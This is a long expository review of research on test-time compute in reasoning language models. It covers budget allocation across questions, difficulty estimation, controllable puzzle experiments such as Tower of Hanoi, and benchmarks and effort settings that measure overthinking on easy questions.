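In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) decide before the model starts whether to give each question 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts. They take a majority vote over the answers, so they don't need a verifier. They aim to maximise average accuracy while keeping the average number of attempts within a set limit.

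One way to divide a limited budget is to set a penalty λ per attempt and give each question the number of attempts b that maximizes its accuracy minus λ·b. Suppose a question's accuracy is 40% with one attempt, 60% with four and 70% with sixteen. If λ is 0.01, these options score 0.39, 0.56 and 0.54, so four attempts are best. If λ is halved, sixteen are best.

For majority voting, comparing whole budgets works better than judging one attempt at a time. Two votes are normally no better than one, because a disagreement produces a tie, but a third vote can break the tie. A rule based only on the gain from the next attempt could therefore stop too early.

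Zhai and colleagues prove that raising the penalty on compute never increases total compute use, so a computer can quickly find the penalty that fits a budget. But compute use falls in jumps, so a single penalty may not use the budget exactly, and their proof that the result is always an exact optimum fails. For example, if a single question can get either one or two attempts and the average budget is 1.5, no fixed choice uses exactly the whole budget. In their experiments, they use the leftover budget by randomly mixing two allocations.

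The method still requires each question's accuracy at every budget. Zhai and colleagues measured this in advance by collecting 48 answers to each of 200 questions. They then trained a small classifier to predict the best number of attempts from 16 features, such as the length of the question, the numbers in it, and an uncertainty estimate from one model call that uses little compute.

The paper proves two bounds on the effect of the classifier's mistakes. The first is on the objective, accuracy minus cost, which falls by at most the classifier's error rate times the largest possible loss on one question. The second is on the average number of attempts over budget, which is at most the error rate times 15, the difference between the largest and smallest budgets. With an error rate of 7%, that allows about one extra attempt per question, which is a lot when the average budget is three. In the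 experiments, the classifier usually assigned fewer attempts than the budget allowed.

With an average budget of three attempts, the method raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on MATH from 51.7% to 57.5%. But the fixed allocation it was compared with used only two attempts per question, which is little better than one. The method beat a random allocation that used nearly all of the budget by 4.1 points, since the random allocation reached 53.4%.

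The classifier's reported 91% to 99% agreement with the best allocation also seems too high. The costs reported for the best allocation match those for all 200 questions, which suggests that the test included the training questions. In a separate experiment that split the data randomly, agreement was 82%, compared with 75% for a classifier that chose one attempt for every question. Even the 82% may be too high, because the pooled data contained each question nine times, and a random split could put copies of the same question in both the training and test sets.

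The best allocation is estimated from noisy measurements. Forty-eight answers to a question make three separate votes of sixteen answers each, so the question's measured accuracy at a budget of sixteen can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Picking the best of several such noisy figures tends to overstate the gain.

The overall pattern nevertheless agrees with the marginal-gain rule. Going from one attempt to sixteen raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by 5.2 points on level 2 MATH problems, 7.2 points on level 3 and 2.9 points on level 4. With an average budget of three attempts per question, the best allocation gave a single attempt to 63% to 69% of the MATH questions, depending on the model. Most of these were easy enough to solve in one attempt or too hard for sixteen to help.

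### The cost of estimating difficulty

An allocator saves compute only if estimating difficulty takes less compute than the attempts it avoids. Damani and colleagues trained a small predictor on the hidden states (internal activations) that a model produces when it processes a question. Once trained, the predictor adds almost no compute. On mathematics and programming, allocation based on its predictions matched the results of equal allocation with up to 50% less compute, assuming a verifier that always recognises a correct answer.

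Small errors in these predictions can waste many attempts when the pass rate is near zero. If an attempt is worth making only when it raises the chance of solving a question by at least 0.001, a question with a pass rate of 1% deserves 230 attempts, so mistaking a hopeless question for this one wastes all 230. Half of Damani and colleagues' programming problems had a pass rate of zero, and at high budgets their allocator did worse on these problems than equal allocation. A version that grouped questions with similar predictions and gave each group a single budget avoided this by treating impossible and nearly impossible questions alike.

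Another approach estimates difficulty from the first few attempts. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (Nguyen, 2026) gives every question two attempts and spends the rest of the budget on those where the two answers differ. The first two answers also count in the final vote, so the estimate takes no extra generations. Accuracy rose by 2.3% on average over equal allocation. But two matching answers can both be wrong, and differing answers may mean that the question is hopeless, so the method can give too few attempts to some questions and too many to others.

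Past runs can supply better estimates of difficulty. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training*, train a small difficulty predictor on the successes and failures a model already produces during reinforcement learning. Reusing the predictor after training cut inference compute by up to 36.4% without loss of accuracy, or raised accuracy by up to 3.2% at a fixed budget.

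Bae measured how accurate estimates of each question's pass rate have to be to help divide the budget when a verifier checks each attempt. The baseline tried the unsolved questions in turn. The main alternative, Thompson sampling, draws a plausible pass rate for each unsolved question from the current evidence and tries the question with the highest draw. When the starting estimates came from a related model's past runs on the same questions, Thompson sampling raised the share of MATH problems that Pythia-1.4B solved from 14% to 27%. The gain shrank as Bae added noise to the estimates, and disappeared when their rank correlation with the true pass rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4.

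Estimates that took less compute barely reached that level on the hardest sets. Gemini and Claude rated or ranked 128 MATH problems from their text, and their judgments correlated at about 0.8 with Llama-3-70B's pass rates but only 0.36 to 0.40 with those of the Pythia models. Sampling 16 fresh answers from a smaller model to estimate difficulty used more compute than it saved. Even a fairly good estimate can lower the score when most questions are easy. In one test with a correlation of 0.77, Thompson sampling scored 4.2 points lower than trying the questions in turn, because it used the estimates to direct attempts away from the few hard questions that remained.

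A system can try to raise its pass rate on a nearly hopeless question instead of just making more attempts. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation with Evolving In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) describes a method that starts with a few attempts at every question and uses them to estimate difficulty. For each unsolved question, it then adds similar questions to the prompt, along with the model's answers. In a preliminary experiment on GPQA-Diamond, prompts built from similar questions raised coverage after eight attempts from 85.9% to 87.9%. This is weak evidence of better reasoning, because the questions have four options and eight random guesses would include the right answer 90% of the time.

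## Experiments on puzzles whose difficulty can be set

On an ordinary benchmark, the harder questions also differ from the easier ones in subject, wording and how often similar questions appear in training data. Any of these differences could make a model write more or fail more often. Some researchers therefore use puzzles whose difficulty they can set, for example by changing the number of disks in a Tower of Hanoi. The rules stay the same as the puzzle grows, and a program can generate new instances and check every move. Researchers can also set the difficulty of the LoRe-Mono questions and of the sums that Wu and colleagues gave to GPT-2 models.

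A larger puzzle may need more steps, offer more possibilities at each step, or both, so a single difficulty setting can change several things at once. One study tried to vary the number of steps and the number of possibilities per step separately.

### Run length and number of states

A finite automaton is a machine that has a fixed number of states and may change state with each symbol it reads. An automaton for parity has two states, even and odd, and starts in "even". A 1 switches the state and a 0 leaves it unchanged. When it reads 00110, it goes through even, even, odd, even and even, so the string has an even number of 1s. The run length is the number of symbols read, which is 5 here. A longer string increases the run length but not the number of states. Checking whether the number of 1s is a multiple of three raises the number of states to 3 without making the run longer.

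In *Critical Thinking*, Lee, Rush and Vafa (2025) describe ten tasks in this way. In one, the model follows a pointer that jumps around a circular list. The number of jumps sets the run length, and the number of positions sets the number of states. Other tasks include checking whether brackets match, tracking football players who swap positions, and predicting the output of short Python programs. The researchers didn't tell the models how long their answers should be. For each combination of run length and number of states, they grouped a model's answers by length and took the length of the most accurate group as optimal.

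Across 11 models, optimal length had an average correlation of 0.80 with run length (ranging from 0.60 to 0.96) but only 0.23 with the number of states. For seven of the models, the correlation with the number of states was between 0.21 and 0.37. The other four ranged from −0.88 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to 0.84 for Qwen2.5-32B. Tasks with similar accuracy could also have different optimal lengths.

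These results suggest that a problem needs more tokens when it has more sequential steps, but not necessarily when each step has more possible outcomes. This agrees with the bound for pointer chasing, where the length of the chain depends on the number of links to follow, not on the length of the list. The results are weaker evidence against Nadgir and colleagues' theory, because the logarithmic growth they predict is easy to miss in noisy data.

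The measure of states is also loose. Five football players count as 5 states, although they can fill five positions in 120 ways, and for the Python programs the measure is the size of the program's syntax tree. In a task about who is lying, the run length and the number of states are always equal, so the task can't separate their effects.

The optimal length in this study also depends on how much each model tends to write, because the most accurate group has to be among the lengths the model produced. If a model writes twice as much when a problem has twice as many steps, its apparent optimum will rise even if length has no effect on accuracy. Where possible, Lee, Rush and Vafa also had the models always choose the most likely next token, which should give one answer per instance. The lengths then vary between instances, and the longest answers may come from instances that are harder than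 others of the same size.

One practical use of the result is to predict the optimal length for new settings from the run length and number of states, then keep only answers close to that length. In tests, average accuracy rose by 0 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1, for example, went from 94.3% to 97.0%. Changes on single tasks ranged from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 18. Some of the gain may come from discarding difficult instances along with their long answers, which raises the measured accuracy without improving any answer. The method also requires previously graded answers to the same kind of task.

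Automata alone do not explain why accuracy should fall beyond the optimal length, since a model could keep confirming the correct final state indefinitely. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-R1 repeatedly recounts a short string of brackets, gets totals of 18, 19 and 20, and finally gives a wrong answer.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known puzzle experiments come from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

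| Puzzle | Task | Size | Fewest moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | n disks | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line with one empty cell, by sliding forward or jumping over one checker of the other colour | n of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | n pairs | 11 for three pairs |
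| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks by moving only the top ones | n blocks | Roughly proportional to n |

The experiments compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model it is built on. Each model had about 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked the list of moves, and a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

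The results fell into three regimes. On the smallest puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the thinking models or better, and used fewer tokens. At medium sizes, the thinking models were clearly more accurate. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model dropped to zero, although the thinking models reached somewhat larger sizes first. DeepSeek-R1, for example, solved 18% of Hanoi puzzles with eight disks and none with nine.

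The models used more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, but began to use fewer near the size at which accuracy collapsed, even though they were mostly far below their token limit. The decline was steepest for OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues take the decline as a sign of a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales.

But writing less on a hopeless puzzle isn't necessarily a fault, since the marginal-gain rule assigns such a puzzle no compute. The experiment recorded how much the models wrote without making them continue, so it can't show whether longer chains would have solved the puzzles.

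The paper also tests for overthinking by checking every complete list of moves in Claude's chain of thought. With one to four disks, a correct list tended to appear early, and later lists were more often wrong. With five to seven disks, accuracy rose slightly as the reasoning went on, and with eight or more it stayed near zero.

The counting method exaggerates the pattern on small puzzles. It includes each list only the first time it appears in a chain, so once a model has found the shortest solution, repetitions of it are left out and any other list recorded later is likely to be wrong. In a published trace for two disks, Claude finds the three-move solution at once and then goes through it six more times. This is clearly wasteful overthinking, but the method would count none of the repetitions. The prompt also contributed to some of them, since the trace quotes a description of the goal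 that omits disk 2.

### Output limits, impossible crossings and solution length

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) argues that the design of the experiments caused the collapse.

The reply's main objection is about output length. A Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens to write, so a 12-disk solution needs about 41,000 tokens and a 13-disk solution needs about 82,000, which is over the limit. In an informal replication, a model wrote that it was stopping to keep its answer short. Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though from few trials.

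But output limits can't explain most of the failures. Listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before the limit. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues add that the first illegal move typically came around move 40 or 50 of the 255 that eight disks require. The request for a program tests whether a model knows the method, which is in many textbooks, not whether it can carry out hundreds of moves without an error.

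The objection to River Crossing was correct. With a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the original paper counted these instances as failures. The revised version leaves them out. The conclusion about this puzzle changes little, because the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

Lawsen also argues that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. Hanoi takes many moves, but each follows from a simple rule, whereas the shortest solution in Blocks World can be very hard to find. Shojaee and colleagues largely agree, and they use size only to compare instances of the same puzzle. The models they tested solved more than half of the Hanoi puzzles that took about 100 moves but failed River Crossing puzzles that took about 10. They suggest that the models had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles in training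 because these are rare on the web.

Even among solvable puzzles, size can be a misleading measure of difficulty. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. When the boat held four, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and used few tokens. Puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three took the most tokens and had the lowest success rates. A larger boat allows so many safe crossings that the number of pairs hardly affects the difficulty.

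They also tested the effect of output limits directly by asking Gemini for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still began to fail at around eight disks. The tokens per request rose with the number of disks, then fell once the puzzle was too large. When two copies of the model took turns on the puzzle, they did worse, but their token use stayed high because they often got stuck moving the same disks back and forth. Token use therefore does not always fall when a puzzle is too hard.

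### Small errors in long solutions

Accuracy can collapse suddenly without a sudden change in reasoning. Suppose a model gets each Hanoi move right 99.5% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. It would solve 86% of puzzles with five disks, 53% with seven, 28% with eight and fewer than 1% with ten, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A constant error rate would also produce an early first mistake, so such a mistake rules out output limits but not accumulating errors.

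Shojaee and colleagues offer two results against this explanation. First, DeepSeek-R1 still collapsed when it always chose the most likely token. This removes random sampling errors, but a model can make mistakes without randomness. Second, the models failed at about the same puzzle sizes whether or not the prompt contained an algorithm, although following a procedure should be easier than finding one. This result is informative for Hanoi, but the "algorithm" for Checker Jumping was a program that tries moves and backtracks, so the model still had to search for the solution.

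In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) varied the length of the solution while keeping the size of the puzzle fixed. They always used ten disks in the Tower of Hanoi and asked for only the first c moves. They shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and the prompt gave a rule for finding the disk to move at each step. Accuracy still fell as c grew for DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini 2.5 models.

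A constant, independent chance of error fits their data poorly. They propose instead that small errors in the model's attention to earlier tokens build up over the text, and that the model makes a mistake once the total passes a threshold. Their formula for accuracy has two parameters, a noise level r and a number q of plausible ways to go wrong. For q = 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

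If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 moves, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. A constant error rate that also gave 63% at 100 moves would give 80% at 50 and 40% at 200. Under the new formula, accuracy therefore stays high for longer and then falls faster, which looks more like a collapse.

The formula fitted most of the eight tasks well, but it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. A good match shows that a steep drop in accuracy can come from a smooth process, but with two parameters fitted to each curve, it doesn't prove that attention errors are the cause. Neither this formula nor a constant error rate easily explains why Claude sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

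### Newer models on the same puzzles

Newer models solve larger puzzles but still fail when the puzzles get large enough. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles, each with several levels of difficulty. At level 4 of Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 still succeeded. On River Crossing, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro remained reliable, while the other models often failed from level 2 onwards. On Checker Jumping, GPT-5 Pro kept succeeding up to a higher level than the others, but no model got through the top levels. GPT-5 Pro's overall success rate across the puzzles was about 80%.

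This study is less informative about where the limits are, because it reports levels rather than numbers of disks or checkers. It also counted any departure from the required output format as a failure, which may partly explain why only two models solved even the easiest level of Sudoku.

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) report error rates for individual steps. They put the best strategy in the prompt, so their tests measure how well models carry out a plan. When each move was a separate request that contained only the current position, o4-mini's error rate on Hanoi with up to 12 disks was at most 8% at every step. On Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. Different models had trouble with different positions.

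Voting independently on each move can't correct such a step, because the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Pushkin and Abbé therefore have the model predict the next move several times. If the predictions disagree, the model plans eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one, and the method picks the first move to lead by three votes. With 13 checkers of each colour (195 moves), this raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 76%. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.2 solved 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour (323 moves).

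By comparison, the models in Apple's 2025 study collapsed at four of each colour, or 24 moves. The difference is partly due to the method, since those models had to find the strategy themselves and write out all the moves in one answer. But the result shows that the size at which a model collapses depends on how the work is divided up as well as on the puzzle. The improvement came from extra compute at a few difficult positions rather than a longer chain throughout. The two newer studies date from the spring of 2026, so they don't cover the strongest current models.

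### Changing strategy as a puzzle grows

If a model changes its method as a problem grows, token use may rise more slowly than the number of possibilities. *Are More Tokens Rational?* tests this with a puzzle in which exactly two of several on/off variables determine an output, through a logical function such as AND. The model sees a table of trials, each showing the variables' settings and the output, and has to find the two that matter.

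It can test one pair of variables at a time against the whole table, or go through the table one trial at a time and cross out every pair that doesn't fit. Testing pairs requires less bookkeeping, but the number of pairs grows from 3 with three variables to 120 with sixteen. The study used 3,000 such puzzles and had a language model classify each chain by its method. The classifications matched human labels on 86% of a sample of 100 chains.

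DeepSeek and Qwen3 models mostly tested pairs of variables when there were few variables, and shifted towards ruling pairs out as the number of variables grew. A single trial typically rules out fewer pairs for XOR, where the output is on if exactly one of the two variables is on. On XOR, the Qwen3 models almost always kept testing pairs, while the DeepSeek models switched to ruling them out less often than they did for other functions.

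DeepSeek-R1's text grew linearly with the number of variables, much more slowly than the number of pairs. The text was longest for XOR and its opposite, XNOR. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy stayed nearly perfect. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model, became less accurate on those two functions as the number of variables grew. When it had to answer without reasoning, it failed almost at once.

The paper concludes that the models are "resource-rational", meaning that they balance accuracy against the amount of computation, although nothing in their training rewarded them for saving it. The change of method is good evidence that they adapt to the structure of a puzzle, but weaker evidence that they balance accuracy against computation. The paper's best statistical model, based on the number of pairs and trials, explains only a modest part of the variation in method. Apart from the direct answers, the study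 also never changed how much a model wrote, so R1 might have been just as accurate with half the text.

### From puzzles to ordinary problems

Puzzles give clean comparisons partly because they leave out much of what makes ordinary problems hard. The main difficulty in the Hanoi tests is carrying out a known method, whereas most of the work in a mathematical proof may go into finding the argument, which may itself be short. Some practical work resembles Hanoi, such as making the same careful change throughout a large program, but a model doing that work can usually run code, which the puzzle tests don't allow.

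Because the difficulty of ordinary benchmarks can't be set, its effect is hard to separate from that of memorisation, as Shojaee and colleagues found on competition mathematics. With equal token budgets, the thinking and non-thinking models they tested performed about equally on MATH-500, but the thinking models were ahead on AIME 2024 and further ahead on AIME 2025. This could mean that reasoning helps more on harder problems. But people scored higher on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while the models scored lower, so the older problems may have been in the models' training data. Famous puzzles can be memorised too, so Raju and Netrapalli shuffled the labels on the disks.

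The exact size at which a model fails on a puzzle is therefore a poor guide to other problems. The relationships are more likely to carry over, especially when they also appear on ordinary questions. For instance, the effort of the models Apple tested fell on large puzzles, and Su and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models on the hardest MATH questions. The link between run length and tokens is harder to apply, because nobody knows in advance how many steps a typical question needs. The 100-pair River Crossing puzzles also show that the size of the input isn't a reliable way to estimate that number.

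## Token counts on trivial and easy questions

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) reported early token counts for the sum 2 + 3 in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*. The reasoning models they tested used, on average, about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary models (1,953% more) to reach the same answer.

### Thirteen answers to one sum

One of those answers came from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. It was 901 tokens long and contained 13 solutions, which Chen and colleagues define as stretches of text that each state an answer. The first took 39 tokens and was correct. The model then counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and redid it in binary and in Roman numerals, reaching 5 each time.

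To measure this kind of repetition, Chen and colleagues define outcome efficiency, the share of a response that the model has written by the time it first states the correct answer. Averaged over N questions, it is

efficiency = (1/N) Σ σᵢ · (T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ),

where Tᵢ is the length of the response to question i and T̂ᵢ is the number of tokens up to the first correct answer. σᵢ is 1 if any solution in the response is correct, and 0 otherwise. For the sum above, this gives 39/901, or 4.3%. An ordinary model that states one answer and stops has an efficiency equal to its accuracy.

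The sum is an extreme case. The table compares DeepSeek-R1 with an ordinary model, Llama-3.3-70B, on larger sets of questions. ASDiv consists of elementary school word problems.

| Questions | Llama: accuracy | Llama: tokens | R1: accuracy | R1: tokens | R1: solutions | R1: efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv | 95.6% | 166 | 97.1% | 845 | 4.5 | 45.9% |
| GSM8K | 92.6% | 220 | 96.4% | 1,056 | 4.3 | 48.9% |
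| MATH-500 | 75.4% | 553 | 96.4% | 2,704 | 4.3 | 51.0% |

R1 used about five times as many tokens as Llama on all three sets. Its accuracy was only 1.5 percentage points higher on ASDiv, but 21 points higher on MATH-500.

R1 and QwQ wrote more on harder questions. Within MATH-500, they used more tokens at each higher difficulty level but repeated themselves less, giving fewer solutions. R1 averaged 4.6 solutions on the two easiest levels and 3.9 on the two hardest, and QwQ averaged 3.7 and 3.0. Harder questions may even account for most of the wasted tokens. Applying the efficiencies in the table to the average lengths gives roughly 460 tokens after the first correct answer on an ASDiv question and 1,300 on a MATH-500 question.

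In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that later solutions add little accuracy. But the remaining cases, up to 8%, could matter. If R1 had always stopped after its first solution, its accuracy on GSM8K could have dropped from 96% to as low as 89%, below Llama's.

Outcome efficiency also counts every check as waste. A model that solved each question correctly and then checked its answer once, using the same number of tokens for the check as for the solution, would score 50%, about the same as R1. The figures for 2 + 3 are better evidence of waste, because a sum that simple doesn't need twelve checks.

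### Two benchmarks with easy questions

The usual benchmarks for reasoning models contain few easy questions, so *THOUGHTTERMINATOR* (Pu, Saxon and colleagues, 2025) introduced DUMB500, a set of 500 questions that people can answer without effort. The questions include simple arithmetic, small talk, basic programming, and short writing tasks such as paraphrasing a sentence.

The ThoughtTerminator paper measures a model's overthinking on a question as the average length of its answers minus the length of the shortest correct answer from any tested model. If the shortest correct answer has 60 tokens and a model averages 900, its excess is 840. The average excess ranged from 3,698 to 11,248 tokens for five reasoning models, and from 90 to 1,755 for eight non-reasoning models. These figures come from MATH-500, GPQA and the ZebraLogic logic puzzles, not from DUMB500, so they mostly describe hard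 questions.

The shortest correct answer is also an unstable baseline. It can only get shorter as researchers add more models or collect more answers, and on a multiple-choice test such as GPQA it may be a lucky guess.

In DUMB500, models that wrote more were no more accurate on the mathematics questions and scored lower on the other three kinds of question. But Pu and colleagues graded small talk and writing tasks partly on conciseness, so long answers there may have lost marks just for being long.

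*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) scores easy and hard questions together, because a test that only penalised length would favour a model that never reasons. For the easy set, a language model wrote questions in 72 fields, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. The researchers kept the 1,327 questions on which eight more answers from the same model all matched its original one, and added 133 problems from the two easiest levels of MATH. The hard set has 60 competition problems and 550 puzzles of 11 kinds. The researchers chose kinds of puzzle on which a small model with reasoning beat a much larger model without it.

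On the easy set, a correct answer with n reasoning tokens scores 1 − n/1,000, or zero if n is 1,000 or more. A correct answer with 250 reasoning tokens scores 0.75. On the hard set, the score is ordinary accuracy. If the two scores are E and H, the overall score is 2EH/(E + H), which is closer to the lower of the two than to the higher. OpenAI's o3 had the best overall score of the 33 models, 71.1%, from 78.6% on the easy set and 65.0% on the hard one. GPT-4.1, an ordinary model, scored 97.1% on the easy set and 21.7% on the hard one, for an overall score of 35.4%.

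| Reasoning model | Easy: accuracy | Easy: reasoning tokens | Hard: accuracy | Hard: all output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 97.1% | 154 | 57.9% | 4,968 |
| o3 | 97.5% | 235 | 65.0% | 6,273 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 706 | 58.3% | 14,035 |
| Qwen3-235B | 98.3% | 1,632 | 55.5% | 12,057 |
| Magistral Small | 95.7% | 3,303 | 42.9% | 16,788 |

All of these models used more tokens on the hard set than on the easy set, from about 5 times as many for Magistral Small to 32 times as many for GPT-OSS-120B. They differed most on the easy set, where Magistral used 21 times as many tokens as GPT-OSS and was slightly less accurate.

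The easy set can't show whether reasoning helps with everyday questions in general, because it mostly contains questions that an ordinary model already answered consistently. Consistent answers can be wrong or debatable. In one published example, a model names the stratosphere as the atmospheric layer that protects the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. The ozone layer is mostly in the stratosphere, but the expected answer is "ozone layer", so the benchmark counts the response as an error caused by overthinking.

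Experiments that change a question without making it harder are more informative. Aggarwal and colleagues added irrelevant options to multiple-choice questions, and five Qwen3 models wrote about 42 more reasoning tokens on average for each extra option. Ruling out an option may take some tokens, but 42 is a lot for one unrelated to the question. Models also wrote much more when the answer was a number, even if the question asked for a simple fact. Both results suggest that the length of a model's reasoning depends partly on how the question looks.

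Simple remedies helped somewhat. Telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut their reasoning on the easy set by 23% without reducing accuracy. Another remedy was a router, a separate model that sends questions it classifies as simple to a mode without reasoning. The router cut the average from 1,544 to 876 tokens on the easy set, but lowered accuracy on the hard set from 45.9% to 41.7% because it misclassified some of the hard questions.

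### The same model with reasoning on and off

Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size and training. Qwen3 models allow a closer comparison because they can answer with their reasoning mode on or off. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues, 2025) tested eight of these models, with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The table shows results for the largest one, with length in words rather than tokens. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions.

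| Questions | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Words, off | Words, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-grade arithmetic (ASDiv) | 97.4% | 100% | 47 | 320 |
| Grade-school problems (GSM8K) | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
| Easy logic puzzles | 96.3% | 100% | 424 | 907 |
| Dates, easiest level | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Dates, hardest level | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |
| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 12.8% | 15.0% | 39 | 1,090 |

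According to the paper, reasoning makes answers to simple questions 5 to 20 times as long. For the largest model, the increase ranged from about 2 times on the logic puzzles to 28 times on SimpleQA. But SimpleQA questions, though they need few steps, are hard for the model, which got 85% of them wrong even with reasoning. A thousand words on such a question may be wasted, but this is a different problem from writing too much about a question the model can easily answer.

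Larger models gained less from reasoning on the easiest tasks. On first-grade arithmetic, reasoning raised the smallest model's accuracy from 88% to 97%, but the 8-billion-parameter model's only from 97% to 99%. On the easiest date questions, which ask for the month a given number of years and months after another, the smallest model improved from 5% to 35%, while the 32-billion-parameter model was always right with or without reasoning. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning stops helping with simple tasks once a model has more than 4 to 8 billion parameters. This agrees with He and colleagues' finding that deeper networks can handle larger problems before they need a chain of thought.

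The conclusion doesn't hold for GSM8K, where reasoning still raised the 32-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 27 points. However, Qwen3 may have been unusually weak with reasoning off. In that mode, the largest model gave very short answers and got only 75% right, while Chen and colleagues measured 92.6% for Llama-3.3-70B. A few more visible steps might have closed much of the gap.

On the paper's date questions, the largest model gained 3.5 points from reasoning at the easiest level and 37 points at the hardest, where the question gives the interval as thousands of days. Most of its answers at the hardest level were still wrong, but the size of the gain doesn't support the paper's claim that reasoning is valuable only in a narrow middle range because it can't help with tasks beyond a model's abilities.

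### Effort settings and the models of late 2026

Since then, AI companies have tried to make their models adjust the amount of reasoning to the question. In November 2025, OpenAI said that GPT-5.1 Thinking was about twice as fast as GPT-5 Thinking on the fastest ChatGPT tasks and twice as slow on the slowest. According to a transcript of the accompanying chart in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), GPT-5.1 used 57% fewer tokens at the 10th percentile of tasks, the same number at the 50th, and 71% more at the 90th.

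These figures show that OpenAI shifted reasoning from some tasks to others, but they don't include absolute numbers. It is also unclear how OpenAI ranked the tasks. The transcript describes the percentiles as levels of difficulty, while OpenAI's caption mentions only the fastest and slowest tasks. If OpenAI ranked the tasks by response length, the chart doesn't show that the extra tokens went to the hardest ones.

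The programmer Simon Willison noted that the same release, GPT-5.1, introduced a reasoning effort of "none" and made it the default for developers.

Anthropic's current models decide for each request whether to reason at all. According to Anthropic, a simple factual question may get an answer with no reasoning at any effort setting, so a question like 2 + 3 can use no reasoning tokens. The settings run from "low" to "max", and Anthropic's *Effort* describes them as a signal to the model rather than a strict token budget. Most Claude models default to "high", but Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 default to "medium". For Claude Fable 5.2, the company says most of the gain in capability is already present at "high" and "max" often adds little. For the older Opus 4.7, it warns that "max" can cause overthinking on some less demanding tasks.

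Other companies choose higher defaults. *Exstill* (2026) reports that the open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 default to their highest setting, as does Meta's Muse Spark Open. A customer who never changes the setting may therefore pay for much more reasoning with one model than with another. The paper also reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's numerical setting from 25 to 100 increased average accuracy on eight reasoning benchmarks from 67.1% to 76.3%, with about 2.5 times as many tokens. On the AIME 2026 competition, the average answer grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens. These are mostly difficult problems, so the figures don't show how many tokens the higher setting adds to an easy request.

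Independent tests suggest that the problem persists, at least in weaker models. *TuringSpace* (November 2026) tested ten models on 125 interactive visual puzzles. It ranked the puzzles by how often the models failed, then compared the amount of reasoning each model wrote on the hardest and easiest quarters. Stronger models concentrated their reasoning on the hard puzzles, while weaker models wrote almost as much on the easy ones. The total amount of reasoning didn't separate strong models from weak ones. But even the easiest of these puzzles may be harder than the questions in DUMB500.

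Models also still keep reasoning long after they reach an answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) asked for a trial answer at each step of the reasoning and found the first one that matched the model's final answer. In five reasoning models, 41% to 52% of the reasoning tokens came after that point. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) measures redundancy differently and puts it at 41% to 74% for six models. The average was 79% on MATH but 61% on the harder GPQA, which fits Chen and colleagues' finding that models repeat themselves more on easier questions. Redundancy varied substantially between 16 responses by the same model to the same question, so a single response is a poor estimate of how redundant a model's reasoning usually is.

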